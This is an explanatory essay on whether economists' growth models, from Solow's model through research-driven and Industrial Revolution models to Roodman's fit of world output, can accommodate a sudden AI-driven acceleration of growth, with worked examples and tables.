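# Whether economists' models of gradual technological change can accommodate a sudden transformation

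## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces, and economists who study it usually treat new technology as a slow influence. A machine or method spreads over decades, adds a little to output each year and moves workers from some jobs to others. Forecasts differ enormously on whether AI will follow the same course. Princeton (2026), in notes on a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, gives two extremes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, and ten years at the lower figure would make an economy 2.6 times as large. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.5 percent in total over a decade.

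Some critics attribute the gap to how economists think. Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics, writes that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a normal technology, a tool in people's hands. Another economist, commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, similarly complained that the profession learns to see capital (machines, buildings, software) only as something that makes workers more productive. These critics charge that economists' picture of the world allows only for slow effects. Both men are reporting impressions of their colleagues, and even if economists do think this way, their equations need not have the same limitation.

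The equations in economists' growth models do not seem to rule out a sudden transformation. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an undergraduate textbook model will produce explosive growth if one plugs in some innocuous-looking numbers. Their own answer to the title's question is "probably not", because they doubt that all the necessary conditions will hold in the next 10 to 15 years, and they think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the stronger theoretical claim that growth models often yield explosive growth by default once AI can replace people on most or all tasks. If economists still expect gradual change, the reason must lie in the particular assumptions and numbers they put into the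 models, which need to be examined one by one.

### What "sudden" can mean

People who argue about a sudden transformation often have different events in mind. One is a fast gain in what machines can do. Moll and Imas think such an explosion is already happening in AI. They see no contradiction with their doubts about growth, because a capability adds to output only when firms use it in work that somebody pays for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effects on American productivity and jobs to be small so far.

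A jump in the level of output is different from a permanent rise in its growth rate. Suppose a technology takes five years to make the economy 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs at about 4 percent instead of 2 percent for those five years, then returns to 2 percent. People stay 10 percent richer than they would have been. Halfway through, the statistics would look exactly like the beginning of a permanent acceleration, so a few years of faster growth are very little help in distinguishing the two.

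Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. In the middle of their three scenarios, AI leaves US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) 8.3 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. In their extreme scenario, it is 32 percent higher, and growth has reached 15 percent a year. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Their analysis stops at 2030, so it doesn't cover whether the 15 percent growth would last.

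The Industrial Revolution brought a rarer change, a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey that also explains the theory to non-economists, describes global growth as rising from near zero to over 2 percent a year.

In explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising. On some paths it rises without limit while output stays finite at every date, and on others output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a "singularity." *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, examines the conditions for a singularity. Suppose output takes 32 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: 16 years, then 8, then 4. The total time stays below 64 years however many doublings are added, so output passes every bound before year 64. Trammell and Korinek point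 out that this is physically impossible. An economy could still follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

Some writers instead call growth "explosive" when it exceeds a certain rate. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* sets the threshold at more than 30 percent a year. By that definition, steady growth of 35 percent is explosive even though it isn't accelerating, while growth that rises from 2 to 3 to 4 percent is not, even if it is on an explosive path in the mathematical sense. One of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* notes that rates above 10 percent have occurred many times in catch-up growth, when a poorer country adopts methods that richer ones already have. These cases are a limited guide for the richest countries, which have no one to copy.

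From here on, a sudden shift means a lasting change in the growth rate, or in the demand for human labour, that arrives within about a decade. Explosive growth counts if it starts soon enough. A one-off gain in output does not count, nor does a leap in capabilities that leaves growth and jobs unchanged. The time limit matters because much of the disagreement is about dates, and an economist can consistently expect an enormous transformation but not a sudden one. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. In the slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth theorist Charles Jones expects AI to bring far more change between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he expects the changes to take about 30 years rather than 5.

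### Growth rates and levels

Growth compounds, and people judge compounding poorly by intuition. An economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size, so to grow M-fold in n years it needs an annual growth rate of M^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in 15 years therefore takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise in the same period takes 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years | Years to double |
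|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 |

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Someone who finds it plausible that Americans will be twice as rich by then is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than double the historical pace. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling on schedule requires 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent.

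They suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if asked this way than if asked for a rate directly. That may well be right, but the difficulty of picturing a number is only weak evidence against it. An American in 1870 would presumably have dismissed the idea of a nearly twentyfold rise in income, which is what 2 percent annual growth produces over 150 years. The conversion is more useful for checking what a forecast implies.

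### How economists describe production

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery it would give the number of loaves from so many ovens (capital, K) and so many bakers (labour, L). A common form is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

With this rule, doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles the bread. Doubling the ovens alone raises output by only 26 percent, because the same bakers have to fill them all. Each further doubling adds another 26 percent but requires twice as many new ovens as the last.

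The term A is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the bakery reorganises its night shift and gets 10 percent more bread from the same ovens and bakers, its TFP has risen by 10 percent. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the output left over after accounting for labour and capital. It therefore includes the effects of better technology, better management and measurement errors.

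The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery has 100 dollars left after paying for flour, and the bakers get 60 and the owner of the ovens gets 40, the labour share is 60 percent. Korinek and colleagues use the same figure for the United States today. In their extreme scenario, the share falls to 45 percent by 2030 while output ends up 32 percent higher. Workers as a group then receive 45 percent of 132, or about 59, compared with 60 percent of 100, or 60, in the smaller economy. Their total pay barely changes, and the owners of capital collect all of the extra income. If output had risen somewhat more, total pay would have increased despite the lower share.

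The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If ovens become 1 percent cheaper relative to bakers, and bakeries respond by using 2 percent more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a discount on left shoes wouldn't lead anyone to buy more left shoes than right ones. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high elasticity, because a small difference in price sends nearly every driver to the cheaper brand.

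An input that becomes more plentiful takes a growing share of spending if the elasticity is above one, and a shrinking share if it is below one. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of an elasticity below one. Food took up much of what people earned when it was scarce, and its share fell as it became plentiful.

The elasticity also determines how far progress in one place can carry the whole. Take a product that needs two equally important tasks, and let a machine multiply the output of one task by 100 while the other stays where it was. The standard formula with a constant elasticity ε is Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a and b are the outputs of the two tasks and ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. It gives these results:

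| Elasticity between the two tasks | Total output rises to |
|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |
| Infinite (two brands of fuel) | 50.5 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite supply of the first task would only double total output. The unimproved task is then a weak link, an essential task whose slow progress limits output however fast the others improve. Jones and Tonetti use the term for economies in which the elasticity among tasks is substantially below one.

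The task model extends this picture to a whole economy. Output comes from many tasks, and labour or capital performs each one, whichever is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues give the examples of reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history. If a lawyer needs two hours to review a contract at 60 dollars an hour, the review costs 120 dollars. Software that does the same job will take over the task if it costs 5 dollars, but not if it costs 200. A task can therefore become automated because the software gets cheaper or because the lawyer gets more expensive. Within a single task, machine and person are substitutes, like the two brands of fuel. Across tasks, Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, which is closer to the shoes, though they acknowledge estimates both above and below one. This range is a concern because the result in the table changes so much between 0.5 and 2.

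### Two kinds of complementarity

Economists call two things complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. In arguments about AI, people use the word to make two different claims that are easy to confuse.

Complementarity between tasks is the low-elasticity case just described, in which cheaper output of one task raises the value of the others. Complementarity between machines and workers means that better machines raise the overall demand for human labour. When tasks are complements, the ones machines don't do become more valuable, but people gain from this only if they do those tasks, so the first kind of complementarity does not establish the second.

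Jones's talk illustrates the difference with radiologists and Uber drivers. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because machines would read the scans. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating that part of the job makes the remaining parts worth more. On his account, wages can rise even when machines take over three quarters of a job's tasks. For an Uber driver, driving is nearly the entire job. Once cars drive themselves, the driver's wage falls, even though getting people across town is as essential to the rest of the economy as before. The radiologists' example does not prove Jones's explanation, but his reasoning does not depend on it. Anyone who argues from "some tasks will resist automation" to "people will have well-paid work" needs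 a further premise about how many people those tasks will employ.

Inferring falling wages from substitution is no safer. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole at no more than one today. If AI pushed it above one, labour's share of income would fall towards zero as machines accumulated. Wages could still rise quickly, so long as people and machines were not perfect substitutes, because abundant capital would keep making each worker a little more productive. Wages could also fall, for instance if investors moved their money out of equipment that workers use and into robots that need no workers.

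### The two percent record

Any account of growth has to explain why US growth has been so steady. Jones, in the essay that shares its title with his talk, puts it at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reproduces Jones's chart of average income per person since 1870 against a straight 2 percent line. Income fell sharply in the Great Depression, rebounded in the Second World War, and then returned close to the line.

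This regularity is odd given how much technology changed over the period. Electric light was still experimental in the 1870s. The internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed. Several of these were general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Some also made research more productive. Yet none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the increase in its owner's productivity is far smaller.

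Jones offers two ways to read this. Perhaps automation does not speed up growth, in which case we should not expect AI to either. Or perhaps growth would have slowed without a steady supply of great inventions, and AI is the next one, which will keep growth at 2 percent for some more decades. He treats both as possible but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate.

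The record also covers only one country, and it begins after the Industrial Revolution had already raised growth from almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek argue in their later paper that, over longer horizons, constant growth is a recent anomaly, and that an economy that accelerated once could do so again. Their argument removes a reason for thinking another acceleration impossible, but it gives little guidance on whether one is close.

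Economists call steady growth and a roughly constant labour share the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. These facts have shaped much of growth theory since. Theorists wanted models that would reproduce both, so the standard models unsurprisingly produce steady growth when given their usual inputs.

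## What keeps growth steady in the standard models

Growth models produce steady growth for different reasons. In the simplest one, the economist assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, so output also grows steadily. In later models, the improvement comes from the work of researchers, but these models also need special assumptions to produce steady growth.

### The Solow model

The usual starting point is the model that Robert Solow set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). With a capital share of one third, output is

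Y = K^(1/3) × (A × L)^(2/3)

Technology now multiplies only labour rather than the whole formula, so A measures how much each worker gets done, and A × L is "effective labour." Here the change is only in notation, since TFP equals A^(2/3). A 50 percent rise in A is the same as a 31 percent rise in TFP.

An economy might produce 100 a year with capital worth 300. If people save 24 percent of their income, they pay for 24 of new capital. Over the same year, 5 percent of the old capital, or 15, wears out (depreciation). Capital therefore grows by 9, or 3 percent. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and A by 2 percent, effective labour also grows by about 3 percent. Both inputs are then 3 percent larger, so output is too, and the same growth rates continue the next year. Output per person rises by 2 percent a year. The economy is on a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and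 technology all grow at constant rates.

Now suppose people start saving 32 percent. In the first year capital grows by 5.7 percent and output by 3.9 percent. The acceleration fades because of diminishing returns. Each additional machine adds less output than the last but wears out just as fast, so replacement takes up more of the saving. Growth drifts back to 3 percent as capital approaches four times annual output. Incomes end up about 15 percent higher than they would have been but grow no faster than before. If A stopped growing, output per person would eventually stop growing too, however much people saved.

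The steady 2 percent thus comes entirely from A, and the model does not explain why A grows at that rate. Economists call such technology exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the model. In Solow's paper, technology appears only among the extensions near the end, where it multiplies output by a factor that rises at a constant rate g. Solow chose this form because it is "especially easy" to analyse.

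Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, looked at papers that project world output to 2100. In most of them, including those that climate forecasters use, technology grows at a constant exponential rate by assumption. Their projections therefore can't count as independent evidence that growth will stay steady.

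A sudden improvement in technology shows what the model does allow. Let A jump by 50 percent overnight. Output rises by about 31 percent at once. It doesn't rise by the full 50 percent, because the more capable workers still have only the old machines. Higher incomes then pay for more capital, and output climbs towards 50 percent above its old path. The gap closes at a yearly rate of roughly

(1 − capital share) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation) = ⅔ × (1% + 2% + 5%) = 5.3%

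so half of what remains disappears in about 13 years. Output is 41 percent above the old path after 13 years and 45 percent above it after 26. The building-up of capital adds only about 0.8 percentage points to growth in the first year, and less each year after that. A very large one-off invention therefore leaves people much richer without changing the long-run growth rate.

A permanent increase in the growth rate of A, by contrast, could cause a sudden shift. If A began to grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2, growth in output per person would rise from 2 to 7.3 percent immediately and then approach 10 percent as capital caught up. Diminishing returns to capital would only soften the start of the shift. The Solow model allows for such a shift but doesn't help in judging whether one is likely.

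### Kaldor's facts and Uzawa's theorem

Economists had good reasons to build models around the Kaldor facts (steady growth and a roughly constant labour share). According to Trammell and Korinek, Kaldor found both in about a century of American and British data ending around 1950, and later work found them in other industrial countries. A model must meet quite restrictive conditions to reproduce both.

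People make capital out of output, so capital can grow as fast as output does, while the number of workers grows slowly and independently of output. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year and the workforce by 1 percent. If doubling all inputs doubles output, effective labour must also grow by 3 percent, so technology has to supply the missing 2 percent by making workers more productive. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that on any balanced growth path, technological progress must act as if it multiplied labour.

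Progress that multiplies capital instead would generally change the labour share. If workers initially receive 67 percent of income and effective capital doubles relative to effective labour, the labour share rises to 80 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and falls to 59 percent at an elasticity of 2. It stays constant only if the elasticity is exactly one, as in the formula above, where the exponents fix the shares whatever happens to technology. Economists who wanted a balanced growth path therefore had to use that formula (the Cobb–Douglas function) or let technology improve labour alone, and they routinely did so.

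Uzawa's theorem describes what technology must be like if growth is balanced, but it gives no reason to expect balanced growth. Solow's own paper includes a case without it, using a production function with an elasticity of 2, in which machines can produce some output without workers. If machines working alone produced half their own value each year, after wear and tear, and people saved 24 percent of their income, growth would approach 12 percent a year without any technological progress. Capital would keep accumulating because its returns would never fall low enough to stop it.

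Trammell and Korinek point out that ordinary growth theory dropped this possibility because capital's share of income would approach 100 percent, which contradicts Kaldor's facts. Economists were therefore right to set it aside when explaining the past century. But their evidence came from a period in which machines could not do most work without people, so it is weaker support for ruling out the possibility in a forecast about machines that might be able to.

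Economic incentives can also favour technology that improves labour. In their revised version, Trammell and Korinek explain that when capital accumulates easily and labour does not, labour is the bottleneck, and inventors earn more by making workers more productive than by improving machines. This would tend to move an economy towards a balanced growth path without anyone having to assume one. But the incentive depends on labour remaining the bottleneck, and it reverses if capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour.

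### Growth from research

By the 1980s many theorists were unhappy with a theory of growth that left out the source of growth. They developed what is now called endogenous growth theory. *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer 1994) describes growth as coming from within the economic system, not from "forces that impinge from outside." Paul Romer's 1990 model centres on research.

The main insight of models of idea-driven growth is that, unlike other goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) illustrates this with office workers. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Doubling the number of factories and workers can double output with the same ideas, so doing this with better ideas more than doubles output. Income per person therefore depends on the total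 number of ideas, and a larger population with more researchers can make everyone richer.

An idea production function describes how research creates new technology. In Jones's version,

yearly increase in A = R^λ × A^φ

where R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work: at λ = 1 twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and at lower values they get in each other's way. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If it is positive, past discoveries help researchers find more, and if it is negative, they have already used up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

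g = R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Romer's model amounts to setting φ = 1, so A drops out of the equation and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. But the same equation implies that doubling research effort should permanently double the growth rate (at λ = 1). Jones objected in 1995 that economic growth had not sped up over the century, even though populations had grown greatly and the share of people doing research had grown even faster.

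His alternative was to let φ be less than one. Technology then becomes harder to improve, in percentage terms, as it advances. Growth stays constant only if the top of the fraction rises as fast as the bottom, which means λ × n = (1 − φ) × g, where n is the growth rate of research effort. The long-run growth rate is therefore

g = λn / (1 − φ)

In semi-endogenous growth models, growth comes from research but continues only while research effort keeps growing. Once the share of people in research stops rising, effort can grow only as fast as the population.

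Nick Bloom, Jones and two co-authors tested the two views in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), comparing research effort with the progress it produced. Their central estimate, as quoted in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, is that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth in income per person constant. Jones reports that the data for the whole economy fit 1 − φ of about 3, if λ is 1. Maintaining the same growth rate then takes eight times as much research each time technology doubles. At one doubling every 13 years, research effort grows eightfold in 39 years. Technology that doubles in 39 years grows by about 1.8 percent a year, so the two figures are consistent.

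Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in individual products, though its strength varies greatly. It was weakest in computer chips, where 1 − φ is about 0.2. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, but chip density had doubled every two years for decades, and each doubling raised the research needed for the next by only about 15 percent. For corn and soybeans, 1 − φ is around 6 or 7, so keeping up the pace of growth after yields double would take at least 64 times the research.

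If 1 − φ is 3 and research effort grows at 1 percent a year with the population, long-run growth is only a third of a percent a year, far below the steady 2 percent. Jones accepts that recent growth has been well above its long-run rate. By his accounting, population growth explains only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can go on improving without limit. On this account, US growth has looked steady for the past 75 years because several temporary forces happened to add up to a roughly constant rate, not because the economy was on a balanced growth path.

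The transition to slower growth need not take long. With the same numbers, Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment implies that technology growth would fall from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent, halfway to its new level, within roughly 15 years after growth in research effort slowed to 1 percent.

The same equation can also produce a temporary burst of growth. Suppose research effort has been growing just fast enough to keep technology growing at 2 percent a year. If research effort suddenly rises fivefold and then resumes its old growth rate, technology growth jumps to 10 percent. But the easier discoveries soon run out, and half of the extra growth is gone in about three years. Growth eventually returns to 2 percent, leaving technology 71 percent more advanced than it would have been. To hold growth at 10 percent, research effort would have to expand by about 30 percent every year. The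 number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, though the number of automated researchers might.

### The knife-edge objection

Solow wrote his 1956 paper to get rid of what he called a knife-edge. In the earlier model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, producing a unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. The economy with capital at three times output would grow smoothly in their model if people saved exactly 24 percent of income. If they saved 20 percent, capital would grow by 1.7 percent a year while effective labour grew by 3 percent, and more and more workers would have no machines to use. Solow let firms vary the proportions, so with 20 percent saving the economy would settle at 2.5 units of capital per unit of output and growth would return to 3 percent. He argued that a striking result is suspect if it depends on one special assumption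 and that assumption is doubtful.

Critics have since used this argument against models of steady growth. Solow himself complained in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) that the new theories began by finding "special ways to assume" that returns to capital are constant. Romer's model needs φ to equal one. The table shows how growth changes over time at nearby values of φ if research effort stays constant and growth starts at 2 percent.

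| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 4% | infinite |

In the very long run, only φ = 1 gives steady growth. Any lower value sends growth towards zero, and any higher value sends it to infinity in finite time. Over a single century, however, 0.9 and 1.1 would be hard to tell apart from 1 in real data. The critics are right that the model can't explain why growth should be steady forever, but φ only needs to be near 1 to explain a steady century. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that φ is about −2 for the whole economy, which rules out this explanation if they are right.

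The problem extends well beyond Romer's model. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Growiec that a wide class of endogenous growth models needs some condition of this sort to produce constant exponential growth. The proof does not rule out an economic mechanism that makes the condition hold, so the dispute is about whether one exists.

Semi-endogenous growth models have the considerable advantage of working for any φ below one, but they still need research effort to grow exponentially, which eventually requires exponential population growth. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, and that reproduction, unlike the accumulation of machines or ideas, is naturally proportional to existing numbers, as when one cell becomes two, then four, then eight. This is a good reason to expect births to depend on how many people there are, but not to expect a constant number of births per person,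 since people choose how many children to have. Davidson notes that the United Nations projects much slower population growth this century, in which case the semi-endogenous model predicts slowing growth in income per person.

Another group of theories includes a mechanism that would by itself keep growth steady. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that in these models a larger population develops a wider range of products. If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, each product gets the same research effort as before, and growth does not accelerate. These models also suggest a different reading of the evidence from Bloom and his co-authors. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with one that has more room for improvement, as Philippe Aghion and co-authors pointed out in 2025. Research on any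 given product would then become less productive over time, although research as a whole would not.

Trammell accepts that objection but finds a serious flaw in the models. Nearly all of them imply that a country could produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products. The remaining products would improve faster and faster, and a large enough quantity of them would make up for the lost variety. It is hard to believe that every government and firm has overlooked this. The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, which assumes that extra researchers on the same product soon achieve very little. Trammell guesses that the growing difficulty of discovery explains most of the fall in progress per researcher, but not all of it. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested another cause, that red tape and changes in research culture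 have made scientists less productive. If so, part of the decline is reversible.

### How good is the fit?

No theory makes steady growth inevitable, so the case for expecting it depends largely on the data, and critics also question how much data there is. In a post reproduced by the blog Climateer Invest (2016), the growth economist Dietrich Vollrath calls the American evidence very powerful but warns that "this is just the US." Davidson finds the pattern less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

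Economists also usually plot income on a proportional scale, which makes growth look steadier than it was. Constant growth is a straight line on this scale, as Conversable Economist explains in *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023), and changes in the growth rate are hard to see. The blog Nintil shows a plot in which population growth falls by half and the line still looks almost straight. US growth did change a little. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts it at 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, and slightly higher afterwards.

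Thomas Philippon, whose work FAI quotes, doubts that growth is exponential. In his account, TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If it started at 100 and gained 2 points a year, its growth rate would fall from 2 to 1 percent over 50 years. In 130 years of US data, he finds only one change in the size of the yearly gain, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. On this reading, growth rates decline slowly over the long run with an occasional jump, and a new general-purpose technology could cause the next jump.

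The case for a steady 2 percent growth trend is still strong. American income per person fell by nearly 20 percent between 1929 and 1933, but by 1939 it was passing its previous peak. An economy with no underlying trend would not be expected to recover so completely. Trammell and Korinek also call the facts Kaldor described in 1957 "remarkably robust" in the decades since and across industrialised countries, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data he already had. The steady growth rate has held up better than the constant labour share, which has fallen in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most.

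The record is therefore good evidence that something kept growth steady, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the causes changed. When forecasting the near future, Davidson gives the record more weight than longer but less reliable historical series. Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that growth stayed steady because the human population grew, which supplied a growing number of researchers. If that is right, growth will slow as populations stop growing, unless something other than people can do the research.

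## How growth theory explains the Industrial Revolution

For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income. Thomas Malthus explained why in 1798. When a new crop or tool raised incomes, more children survived, and the larger population had to live off the same land until incomes fell back to their original level. The standard models of steady growth leave out both land and this population response, so they can't explain how any country escaped this cycle. But mainstream theory also includes models of the escape, which use largely the same components.

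### A technology that waits until it pays

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, gave firms two ways to make the same product. The "Malthus" technology needs land as well as labour and capital, while the "Solow" technology needs only labour and capital. Both are always available, and firms use whichever is profitable. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, later ran the model on English data from 1245 to 1845, using these production functions (T is land, and each technology has its own TFP):

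Malthus: Y = A_M × K^0.10 × L^0.65 × T^0.25

Solow: Y = A_S × K^0.35 × L^0.65

The supply of land is fixed, so with the Malthus technology, which uses land, doubling the workers and capital raises output by only 68 percent. A 1 percent improvement in technique can support about 4 percent more people at the same income per person. The population grows by that amount, so living standards stagnate even though technology is improving.

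Firms adopt the Solow technology once it can cover its costs, which happens when

A_S ≥ (r / 0.35)^0.35 × (w / 0.65)^0.65

where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. As long as population growth keeps pulling wages back to their old level, the right-hand side stays roughly constant. If A_S grows at all, it must eventually get there, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable." Afterwards land no longer holds the economy back, and incomes can keep rising.

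In this model, growth can change suddenly even if invention does not accelerate. A technology may improve for centuries without affecting output because it is still too expensive to use. The model does not explain why the technology improves, but assumes that it does, as in Solow's own model.

The switch is also slow. In the English simulation, 12 percent of workers use the Solow technology in 1745, and the share does not pass 95 percent until 1895. Some workers always stay on the land because it has no other use in the model, and the new technology at first improves by only 10 percent every 25 years.

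### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wanted to explain the progress itself. The model assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast:

growth rate of A = c × P

where P is population and c is inventiveness per person. Under Malthusian conditions the population grows in proportion to technology, so its growth rate must also be proportional to its size:

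growth rate of P = k × P

Here k is c divided by land's share of income. Starting from a population P₀, the solution after t years is

P = 1 / (1/P₀ − k × t)

The denominator shrinks to zero after 1/(k × P₀) years, at which point population is infinite. Output is also infinite, because income per person is constant in this version of the model.

Kremer tested the equation on 37 population estimates reaching back a million years and found that annual population growth rose by roughly 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. At that rate, the population would take 95 years to go from 1 to 2 billion, 48 years from 2 to 4 billion, and 24 years from 4 to 8 billion. It would become infinite 191 years after reaching 1 billion. The actual population went from 2 to 4 billion between about 1930 and 1974, close to the predicted pace, but 45 years later it was only 7.6 billion.

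A natural experiment also supports the theory. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. Kremer puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they differ in many ways besides size. Kremer also acknowledges that, to match the Old World's population density, the model needs a value of k about six times as high as the one from the population record.

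In this theory, growth can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, provided that discoveries keep allowing the population to grow. In the notation used earlier for research (with λ = 1), growth accelerates if 1 − φ is smaller than 1 divided by land's share of income. With a land share of one third, which Kremer considers generous, the limit is 3, equal to Jones's estimate of 1 − φ for the modern American economy. If capital is included and land's share is only a tenth, the limit is 10.

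### Why the acceleration stopped

They stopped doing so when birth rates fell. People can have only so many children, so technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, and incomes rose. Kremer adds that parents have fewer children once incomes are high enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar equation and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

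Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy uses this change in fertility to explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then became steady. At first, higher output led to more labour, capital and technology, which together had increasing returns. Once richer people stopped having more children, higher output added only to capital and technology, and their returns were not high enough to keep growth accelerating. On this account, acceleration could resume if higher output could again produce more labour or a substitute for it.

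Kremer takes the fall in birth rates from the evidence, whereas Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), derive it from parents' choices. In their model, too, a larger population speeds up technological change. Faster change makes schooling more valuable because educated people adapt better. Eventually parents start paying for it, and their better-educated children speed up technological change further. At first, rising incomes also allow families to have more children. Later, parents choose to have fewer and educate each one more, so population growth falls while incomes keep rising. As Hansen and colleagues note, sustained growth in this model comes from a higher return on skills, whereas in Hansen and Prescott's model it comes from a production method that uses less land.

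Population alone may not explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) combines the feedback between people and ideas with changes in property rights, which affect how much inventors gain from their work. Such changes could start growth earlier in one place than in another with the same population.

### World output as one accelerating process

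If growth has risen with the size of the economy for 12,000 years, the record might also help with forecasting. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) assembles estimates of world output and fits a statistical model to them. The table gives some of the estimates in 1990 dollars, with growth rates calculated from them.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | World output (billions) | Yearly growth since previous row |
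|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.07% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.17% |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | 0.19% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.5% |
| 1870 | 1,276 | $884 | $1,128 | 0.8% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
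| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.9% |

Roodman's model is roughly

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s reflects how much output people reinvest and δ allows for depreciation. If B were zero, growth would be steady on average. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. The random shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions.

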